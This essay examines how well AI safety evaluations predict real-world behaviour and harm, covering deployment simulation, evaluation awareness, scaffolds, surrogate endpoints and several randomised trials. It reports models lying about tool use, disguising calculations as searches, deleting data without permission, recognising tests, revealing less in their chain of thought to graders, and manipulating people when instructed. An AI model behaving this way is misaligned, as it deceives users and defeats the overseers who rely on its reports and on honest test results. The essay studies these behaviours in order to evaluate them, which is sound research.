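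The simplest test of a forecast is whether it gets the direction of change right. Williams and colleagues compared simulation with OpenAI's usual method, Challenging Prompts, which uses real conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. Challenging Prompts covers nine kinds of content, giving 27 comparisons over three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate in deployment changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts seven times (54%). Over all 27 comparisons, simulation was correct 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

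The gap of 92% to 54% somewhat overstates simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so the results couldn't show whether the next model would be better or worse. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven.

Simulation also forecasts how often a model misbehaves after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and real rates across 60 combinations of model release and type of misbehaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15.

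The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and their ranking changes little from one model to the next. Knowing roughly which kinds are more common, for example that ChatGPT invents facts more often than it praises extremists, is enough to get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that copies GPT-5.2's rates.

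The researchers' own test of overall accuracy gave a similar result. They had predicted that simulation would be more accurate than assuming that nothing changes, but it was not (p = 0.66). Simulation was closer to the truth for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, though its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of the individual results, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
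|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as its predecessor. No one could have predicted this increase from the old rate alone. The simulation also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but that rate rose. The correct prediction and the wrong one nearly cancel out in the overall score.

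The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does sums with its web browser tool while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation also predicted a steep fall, whereas the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

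Simulation did best where rates changed most. It was closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and for three of the other nine. Nobody knows before release which kinds will change. But a developer can never use a no-change forecast to catch a deterioration before release, however accurate it is on average, so the simulation is worth having for that purpose even though it did not beat the no-change forecast overall.

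Such a warning requires the behaviour to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts this study's detection limit at about one case per 200,000 messages. According to a later reconstruction, the audit in step 3 would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. This is the only new misbehaviour available for checking the audit, and it was fairly common.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people's conversations change after release. Williams and colleagues separated these by running a second simulation once GPT-5.4 was in use. This time GPT-5.4 regenerated replies to its own conversations. Write F for the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, S for the rate in the second simulation and R for the real rate. Then

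F / R = (F / S) × (S / R).

F, S and R all come from the same model. F and S also share the simulated product, so F / S reflects only the difference in conversations, while S and R share the same mix of conversations, so S / R reflects only the difference between the simulated and the real product. These differences can offset each other, so if the simulated product halves the rate of some misbehaviour and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

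For GPT-5.4, most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated product and the real one. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the four models were similar products released over seven months. A new feature that changes what people use ChatGPT for could make old conversations much less useful for predicting failure rates, and those rates can drift even while the model stays the same.

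Tools are the hardest part to simulate. A coding agent may call hundreds of them, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to tell a real transcript from a simulated one chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator a copy of the original code, the original transcript and examples of past tool responses, among other aids, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

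The check after release can miss grading errors because the same graders produce both the forecast and the rate measured after release. If they overlook half of all harmful replies, both numbers will be half as high as they should be and will still agree. Good agreement is therefore evidence only about the simulation, and the graders need to be checked separately.

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts but could not check all of them. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the simulation had changed too much since the previous release to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with real rates. The card also reports that a simulation of coding work inside the company correctly forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. Monitoring of the model's use inside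 OpenAI found increases of similar size to those forecast.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether auditors could instead use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, had five of the company's newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT.

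In Sheahan and Carroll's post, the forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. The paper by Williams and colleagues gives an average of 2.44 because it covers only three of the five models. For those three, forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75. Forecasts that are off by a factor of three are accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to show whether a safeguard has cut a failure rate by a third.

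Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Hiding the chain of thought from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of how often models conceal their uncertainty became about three times worse.

Predictions based on WildChat were much less accurate for misbehaviour related to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and few resembled such work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents as for the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average of 3.6, which covers eight kinds of misbehaviour, including these six. The direction of the difference is therefore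 more trustworthy than its size.

They also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these also had a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts, rather than how a model would behave when the stakes are high. In either case, two offline evaluations that agree could both be wrong about deployment, and nobody compared the other companies' models with their real traffic.

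### When a model recognises a test

Some test prompts are easy to tell from real ones, and a model that recognises a test might behave differently in it. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by showing transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The copy correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests of mathematics, coding, cheating and deception. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The clues were often crude, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file named solution.py.

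These percentages show that the transcripts contain enough clues for a model to recognise a test when asked, but not that GPT-5.2 noticed the clues while it was working or that noticing them changed what it did. The copy recognised 99.9% of the transcripts from a school mathematics competition, but knowing that a problem is part of a test does not change its correct answer.

The model's chain of thought provides more direct evidence. In tests of whether a model will scheme against its developers, GPT-5.2 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The share was 44% in a large set of tests about sabotaging a safety evaluation, and zero in several other sets. Another model read the transcripts and rated how much such thoughts had influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average rating was 1.14 in the scheming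 tests and 0.0006 in real use.

That suggests recognizing a test sometimes affects a model's behavior, but a rating of influence is an opinion about a text. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give the model the same task with and without the clues that it is a test, and compare what it does. Recognition might make a model behave better because it expects to be graded, or more recklessly because it believes nothing real is at stake. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it.

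OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It uses "oversight gaming" for the narrower case in which the model also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Only oversight gaming makes a test score misleading.

Simulated conversations look so much like real ones that models mostly don't recognise them as tests, but a model's intentions can still be hard to read. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The same card reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI's graders had judged GPT-5.6's coding work by reading its chain of thought. If they did the same for Astra, part of the improvement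 could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning rather than behaving better.

### The same model in different software

Most safety benchmarks send questions straight to a model, which products rarely do. Products often wrap the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, makes it check its own work or splits a task into parts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models score as well on safety benchmarks when they run inside a scaffold. Six models answered four benchmarks directly and through three scaffolds. The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, refusing the right requests, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

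Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance, but added the sycophancy benchmark and one of the models later. The study collected 62,808 replies and analysed 60,112. The excluded replies included empty ones and those for which a provider had supplied the wrong model. The study blinded the scoring so that signs of the scaffold could not influence the grader. This mattered only for the 19.3% of replies that a language model judged, because a program scored the rest by comparing the chosen option with an answer key.

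The study could also show that a scaffold makes no important difference, rather than merely fail to detect one. Gringras set the equivalence margin beforehand at 2 percentage points in either direction. A scaffold counts as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for its effect lies within that margin.

Two of the scaffolds passed because their effects, though statistically distinguishable from zero, were too small to matter by the study's standard. One lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, and the other has a second copy of the model criticise the first one's answer. Each lowered the share of safe replies by 0.8 points, with intervals from about −1.2 to −0.3 for the first scaffold and −1.4 to −0.3 for the second.

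The third scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate copy of the model and combines the answers. It lowered the share of safe replies from 75.9% to 68.6%, or by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). Much of this fall is probably due to the benchmarks' format. Three of the four are multiple-choice, and when the scaffold split a question, the copies were almost never given the answer options. Gringras restored the options for 200 questions. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 189 answers were safe without a scaffold, 157 with map-reduce and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored. This change recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in four of five models, and none of it in Meta's Llama 4. Restoring the options also added instructions to the prompt, which may account for some of the recovery.

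A company that ran these models in a map-reduce scaffold and repeated the benchmarks would see the lower scores. But its users might not encounter more bias or falsehoods, because people seldom ask a chatbot to choose between lettered options.

The average also hides opposite effects. With the map-reduce scaffold, Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse on sycophancy, while Llama 4 did 18.8 points better on the same questions. Neither result would help predict the scaffold's effect on a seventh model.

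These results led Gringras to run a smaller, exploratory experiment on question format. Five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words.

| Benchmark | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, own words | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
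| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format alone changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, except on a small set of factual questions about AI, where it made almost no difference. "Format" here includes the scoring method, since a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the others. Some of the difference may therefore come from the scoring.

For a developer choosing between two models, the change in their order matters more than the change in their scores, because an equal shift in every score would leave the comparison intact. In the multiple-choice version, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was less sycophantic than Opus 4.6, resisting the user's opinion in 57.1% of answers against 42.1%. When the models answered in their own words, Opus was less sycophantic, at 75.0% against 60.0%. A safeguard could likewise raise a score in one format and not in the other.

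### Forecasting a rate or estimating an effect

Most of this evidence concerns how often a new model will misbehave. Predicting that accurately may not help establish whether a particular safeguard reduces misbehaviour. Suppose a simulation correctly forecasts that hateful replies will fall from 40 to 25 per 100,000 with the next model, but the developer has changed the training data, the refusal training and a classifier at the same time. The developer can't tell from the forecast which change to keep.

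Simulation could answer the second question if researchers changed only the safeguard. They would take a sample of, say, 200,000 real conversations and have the same model reply to each one twice, once with the safeguard and once without. Graders would then label both replies without knowing which was which.

| | Bad reply with safeguard | Acceptable reply with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reply without safeguard | 60 | 60 |
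| Acceptable reply without safeguard | 18 | 199,862 |

In this invented example, there are 120 bad replies without the safeguard and 78 with it, a reduction of 35%. The difference is 42 replies, or 21 per 100,000. Its uncertainty depends only on the conversations in which the two replies received different labels, of which there are also 78. The standard error is about √78, or 8.8 replies, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 30 fewer bad replies per 100,000. Two separate samples of conversations with the same totals would give a wider interval of 7 to 35.

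There is no confounding, because the two sets of conversations are identical. The researchers also see both outcomes for the same case, which is impossible with people (Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference). But a model's replies vary by chance, so some of the 18 conversations in which only the reply with the safeguard was bad might have had a different result on a second try. Generating two replies to each conversation without the safeguard would show how often replies differ by chance alone.

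Comparing one simulation with another also removes some forecasting errors. Suppose the simulated rates of bad replies are 60 per 100,000 without the safeguard and 39 with it, but the real rates are twice as high, at 120 and 78. The estimated difference is then half the true difference, but the estimated 35% reduction is correct. OpenAI uses this reasoning in the GPT-5.6 card, where it compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5 instead of with GPT-5.5's real rates. In the coding simulation, both models continued the same transcripts. These comparisons are between whole models, which differ in far more than one safeguard.

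In the closest published example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on hand-picked, difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, both with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Running the same comparison on randomly sampled conversations would show how much the safeguard changes the rate of bad replies in ordinary use. This method could also have separated the new model's effect on replies from the effect of rerouting in OpenAI's October 2025 mental-health update.

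Errors cancel only when they equally affect the replies produced with and without the safeguard. A safeguard that checks web pages before the model reads them would be hard to assess in a simulation with made-up pages. Graders can also favour one set of replies. If a safeguard adds a sympathetic opening sentence to every answer, and the grader is more lenient towards those answers, the safeguard will seem to reduce harmful content even if it doesn't.

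Simulation also stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts, but extra turns could matter more for a safeguard, whose effect may depend on what the user does next. For example, a user may rephrase a refused request until the model complies. OpenAI has tests in which a language model plays a user who responds to each answer, and their results don't always agree with those of its single-reply tests. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for self-harm rose from 0.917 to 0.945 in the single-reply test and fell from 0.868 to 0.856 in the longer conversations. Those changes are small and could be noise. Tests with an artificial user can show whether the model keeps responding safely over ten messages, but not whether a real person in distress would keep typing, close the app or phone a friend.

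## When a model behaves better, are people harmed less?

Even in production, a lower rate of bad replies is only a surrogate endpoint, because harm depends on what people do with those replies. Medicine has decades of experience with surrogates, including drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths among patients who had had heart attacks.

### The antiarrhythmic drugs

Many heart attack survivors develop extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who do are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and the FDA approved both because of that effect (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000, *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*). Doctors expected that suppressing the beats would reduce deaths.

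The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that expectation. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators recruited 2,309 heart attack survivors, tried up to three drugs on them and recorded their heartbeats. In 1,727 of the patients (75%), one of the drugs suppressed the irregular beats. The investigators randomly assigned only these patients to take either that drug or a placebo. The table shows the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

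| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

The drug had already suppressed the irregular beats in every patient in this comparison, so a failure to suppress them can't explain the extra deaths. A similar result for a chatbot would be if a safeguard demonstrably improved the replies to a group of suicidal users, and more of them then died.

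Fainting, angina and nonfatal heart attacks were about as common with the drugs as with placebo, so tracking these milder events did not reveal the danger. Some of the extra deaths were not from arrhythmia. Eleven patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with three on placebo. The investigators could not explain how the drugs had caused the deaths.

A surrogate can also look better because of the harm it is supposed to detect. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, in 95 patients with suspected heart attacks. In the sixth week, two of the 24 patients on lorcainide whose heartbeat could still be recorded had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. By then, nine patients on lorcainide and one on placebo had died. The researchers concluded that the drug was an effective antiarrhythmic. A chatbot's failure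 rate could similarly fall if a safeguard drove the most distressed users to another app, because the developer would no longer have their conversations to grade.

The investigators did not know whether the antiarrhythmic result applied to other kinds of patient, and *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that treatment guidelines later extended the warning to people with other heart diseases without relevant data. The deaths on two of the drugs also did not establish whether the third, moricizine, was harmful, and the investigators went on to test it separately (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992)). The trial proves that an intervention can improve a plausible surrogate while making the real outcome worse, but it is not evidence that AI safeguards usually do this.

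### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice, who would later compare the Women's Health Initiative's hormone trial with its cohort study, proposed a formal test for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Let Z be 1 for a user who gets the safeguard and 0 for one who does not. Let S be the surrogate, such as whether the chatbot's reply is acceptable, and T the true outcome, such as whether the user attempts suicide in the next 30 days. Write f(T) for the distribution of T, and f(T|Z) for its distribution once we know Z. Prentice's definition is then

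f(S|Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T|Z) = f(T).

In words, the safeguard has no effect on replies exactly when it has no effect on suicide attempts. A trial that measures only replies could then answer the question about attempts. Checking the definition directly would take a large number of trials, so statisticians use four criteria that a single trial can address:

- f(S|Z) ≠ f(S): the safeguard changes the replies.
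- f(T|Z) ≠ f(T): the safeguard changes the rate of attempts.
- f(T|S) ≠ f(T): users who get acceptable replies have a different rate of attempts from those who get bad ones.
- f(T|S, Z) = f(T|S): among users who got the same kind of reply, those with and without the safeguard have the same rate of attempts.

The last criterion matters most because it rules out any effect of the safeguard other than through the reply. Suppose 1% of users attempt suicide after an acceptable reply and 2% after a bad one, and a safeguard raises the share of acceptable replies from 80% to 95%. If the safeguard affects risk only through the replies, the overall risk falls from 1.20% to 1.05%. But if it also makes the chatbot seem cold, which discourages users from confiding in it later and adds 0.2 percentage points to everyone's risk, the overall risk rises to 1.25% despite the same improvement in replies.

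Few surrogates can meet these criteria. Showing that a safeguard changes the rate of attempts requires the trial that the surrogate was meant to replace. The last criterion is harder still, since a study that finds no remaining difference may have been too small to detect one. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015) explain in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* that the criteria can therefore show that a surrogate is bad but never that it is good. They also warn that the criteria do not rule out the kind of reversal that occurred with the antiarrhythmic drugs. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial planners, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

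One response was to estimate how much of a treatment's effect the surrogate explains, instead of requiring it to explain the whole effect. But this "proportion explained" can exceed 100%, as it did when Buyse and colleagues calculated it for two ovarian cancer trials and got 134%.

MacCormick and colleagues also describe three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele that anyone can ask before trial data exist. The questions are awkward for a developer when applied to crisis replies.

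- Could the treatment do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate? A referral to a hotline may satisfy the grader and still leave the user feeling dismissed.
- Could the surrogate and the outcome be related only through confounding? Users who state their problem clearly may get better replies and also be at lower risk to begin with.
- Could the treatment improve the surrogate in one group of people, while the surrogate affects the outcome only in another? A safeguard might mostly improve replies to users who mention suicide openly, some of whom would have sought help anyway, and do little for those who only hint at it.

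If the answer to each question is "probably not", the surrogate is more trustworthy, though that remains a judgement. For crisis replies, the answer to none of the three questions is obviously "no".

### Comparing effects across many trials

Buyse and colleagues proposed comparing treatment effects across a set of trials. In trial i, let αᵢ be the treatment's effect on the surrogate and βᵢ its effect on the true outcome. If trials with a large α also have a large β, researchers can predict a new treatment's benefit from its effect on the surrogate. They judge a surrogate by the trial-level R², the share of the variation in β that α accounts for. A second measure, the individual-level R², describes how well a patient's surrogate predicts that patient's outcome.

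Finding that users who get more bad replies are more likely to come to harm would not show that improving the replies reduces harm. For example, patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, but the drugs that suppressed the irregular heartbeats raised the death rate.

In ovarian cancer, Buyse and colleagues tested whether the time until the disease worsens can stand in for survival time. Four trials were too few for the method, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial, which gave 50 units. The trial-level R² was 0.94 and the individual-level R² about 0.89, and they accepted the surrogate. Using it would save only a modest amount of time, because most patients died within a year of the disease worsening.

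Their other example was a trial for an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. They asked whether the change in eyesight after six months could stand in for the change after a year, and judged the trial-level R² of 0.69 and the individual-level R² of 0.48 too low. Both changes came from the same measurement on the same patients, taken six months apart. An automated grade for a chatbot's reply is much further removed from a suicide attempt.

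### Validating a benchmark with five safeguards

To validate a safety benchmark this way, developers would need to measure how each of a set of safeguards affects both benchmark results and people in a randomised field trial. In a hypothetical example, the benchmark consists of difficult crisis conversations and the field trials count episodes of self-harm.

| Safeguard | Fall in benchmark failures | Fall in self-harm in the field trial |
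|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 10% | 3% |
| Crisis message | 20% | 4% |
| Classifier | 30% | 12% |
| Transfer to a more careful model | 40% | 11% |
| Retrained model | 50% | 20% |

The benchmark looks excellent. The correlation between the two columns is 0.94 (R² = 0.88), and the best-fitting line is

fall in self-harm = 0.41 × fall in benchmark failures − 2.3.

But with only five safeguards, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.34 to almost 1. Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments regards a surrogate as highly reliable only if the lower end of that interval is at least 0.85 (Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*). If the correlation stayed at 0.94, the benchmark would need about 20 safeguards, each with its own field trial, to meet that standard.

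Predictions from the line are also imprecise. For a new safeguard that cuts benchmark failures by 40%, the predicted fall in self-harm is 14%, with a 95% prediction interval of 4% to 24%. If the safeguard cuts failures by less than about 29%, the interval includes zero, so the benchmark result would not establish any benefit. Statisticians call this 29% threshold the surrogate threshold effect.

Even these predictions depend on the new safeguard working in much the same way as the first five. Suppose the next one makes the chatbot end any conversation about suicide after giving a hotline number. It cuts benchmark failures by 45%, but self-harm rises by 5% in its field trial. Including this sixth safeguard lowers the correlation from 0.94 to 0.33. The developer could not have learned from the benchmark results that this safeguard was different.

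Weir and Taylor describe a hierarchy of evidence for surrogates. The lowest level is biological plausibility, the middle level is an association between surrogate and outcome in observational data, and the highest is evidence from randomised trials that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. A benchmark based on experts' views of a good reply provides the equivalent of the lowest level.

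Medicine often falls short of its own standard, and anyone applying that standard to AI developers should take this into account. Weir and Taylor cite a review of US cancer drug approvals based on surrogates, in which 61% had no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality. Such leniency risks overstating the benefits of treatment. In a comparison of 185 trials in leading journals, 62% of those that used surrogates reported a benefit, against 37% of those that used outcomes that matter directly to patients. The estimated effects were also 28% to 48% larger in the trials that used surrogates.

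### Novices in a laboratory

We can learn something about this link without waiting for 20 field trials, because a few randomised studies have already measured what people achieve with models that do well on tests. The most demanding study, run in a biology laboratory, addressed the worry that AI might help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Models had begun to beat experts on biology benchmarks, and OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

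*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores translate into practical skill. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone, using harmless materials, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

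The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is wide because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it cannot rule out that AI doubles a novice's chances. The trial is more informative about the absolute difference in success rates. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the rate with AI between about 10 percentage points lower and 7 points higher than the rate without it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12%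 without, a 15-point gain that is outside that range.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group got that far. A model fitted to all the tasks together after the trial estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. It is fair to say that AI helped much less than the benchmarks suggested, but too strong to say that it had no effect.

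Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. For DNA assembly, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with AI submitted their first orders for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to order the right ones. The second is that participants may have used the models badly. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped diagnose a failed experiment. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

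Novices do much better with AI on tasks they can complete on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biology benchmarks, with or without AI. AI access raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the virology troubleshooting test, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. These novices could evidently get useful answers from a model, but much of the benefit may disappear when someone has to carry out the instructions by hand.

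### Patients and exam scores

In medical advice, a model's benefit can be lost in its conversation with the user. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people written descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally use. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people who used their usual sources.

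Some users left out important symptoms, and some did not adopt a correct suggestion from the model. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. The result for simulated patients also matters for safety testing, because developers use simulated users to test how a chatbot behaves in a crisis.

The Oxford trial is good evidence against treating exam scores as proof that a medical chatbot is ready for patients. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, but a patient has to decide which facts to mention. However, the trial did not measure effects on patients' health. Its participants were not ill, and it counted correct choices on paper. Kaul and Khurshid's complaint that medical AI research neglects what happens to patients would apply to it too.

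### Manipulation and its effect

Both trials varied access to a capable model. A Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the question about safeguards because it varied how badly the model behaved. It included nine experiments on public policy, investment and dietary supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

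The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. In two of them, Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade participants to take one side of a question. The model was told to use specific manipulative tactics in one of these groups; in the other, it got no such instructions and was told not to deceive. The third group read cards with arguments slanted towards one side. Afterwards, the researchers recorded whether people had changed their minds and whether they would act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. The petitions, investment funds and supplements were all fictitious.

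Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not. If a safeguard had produced that difference, the developer could have reported a 71% fall in manipulative replies.

The two versions of the model had nearly the same effect on people. In the policy experiments, both changed people's minds and won signatures more often than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other on any measure. The exceptions were in the other two subjects, where instructions to manipulate made people more likely to strengthen their existing view about an investment and to switch to the other supplement. The researchers had checked the automated judge and counted tactics only in policy conversations,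 so nobody knows how much more manipulative the replies about investments and supplements were.

In Prentice's terms, the instructions changed S (the rate of manipulative replies) without a detectable change in T (persuasion). This doesn't show that T stayed the same, since a small difference could have gone undetected. But anyone who had used S to predict T would have expected a large difference in persuasion in the policy experiments.

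The individual tactics gave mixed results too. People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged the other side. But the tactics were not randomly assigned, and a model may appeal to guilt mainly when someone is already resisting, so a developer could not safely conclude that such appeals are harmless. Results also differed between countries, and most comparisons between India and the other two countries were statistically significant, so a benchmark validated on American users might need to be validated again elsewhere.

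### A trial with a safeguard in every group

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a large trial that included a safety classifier. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Their well-being was no better than the control group's.

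The classifier was a smaller language model, trained on more than 6,000 replies that experts had rated for harm. It screened each of GPT-4o's replies before the participant saw it, and the system replaced any reply flagged as harmful with a new one. After a manual review, the researchers judged that 0.09% of all replies might have contained harmful advice, and that without the classifier, 22 participants would have seen at least one such reply.

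The classifier screened replies in all nine groups of the trial rather than being randomly assigned to some of them, so the trial can't show whether it improved anyone's well-being. Neither the low rate of harmful advice nor the absence of lasting harm is evidence that it did. The rate may also be an underestimate, because the researchers reviewed only flagged replies and would not have counted any harmful advice that the classifier missed. Even if half the participants had gone without the classifier, only about 11 people would have seen a reply it would have blocked, far too few to shift a group's average well-being.

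The study did randomise a simpler safeguard. Half of the people who discussed a problem talked to GPT-4o with safety-oriented instructions, and the other half to GPT-4o with minimal ones. The safety-oriented instructions made the model give less advice, but had no detectable effect on how often the classifier flagged a reply, on well-being or on symptoms of anxiety and depression. These results don't rule out a benefit, because the classifier flagged so few replies that the comparison was imprecise. The classifier also removed the replies it recognised as harmful from both groups, so the instructions could hardly protect anyone by preventing them. Researchers would have to compare the instructions without the classifier to learn what they do on their own, and vary both to learn what the classifier adds.

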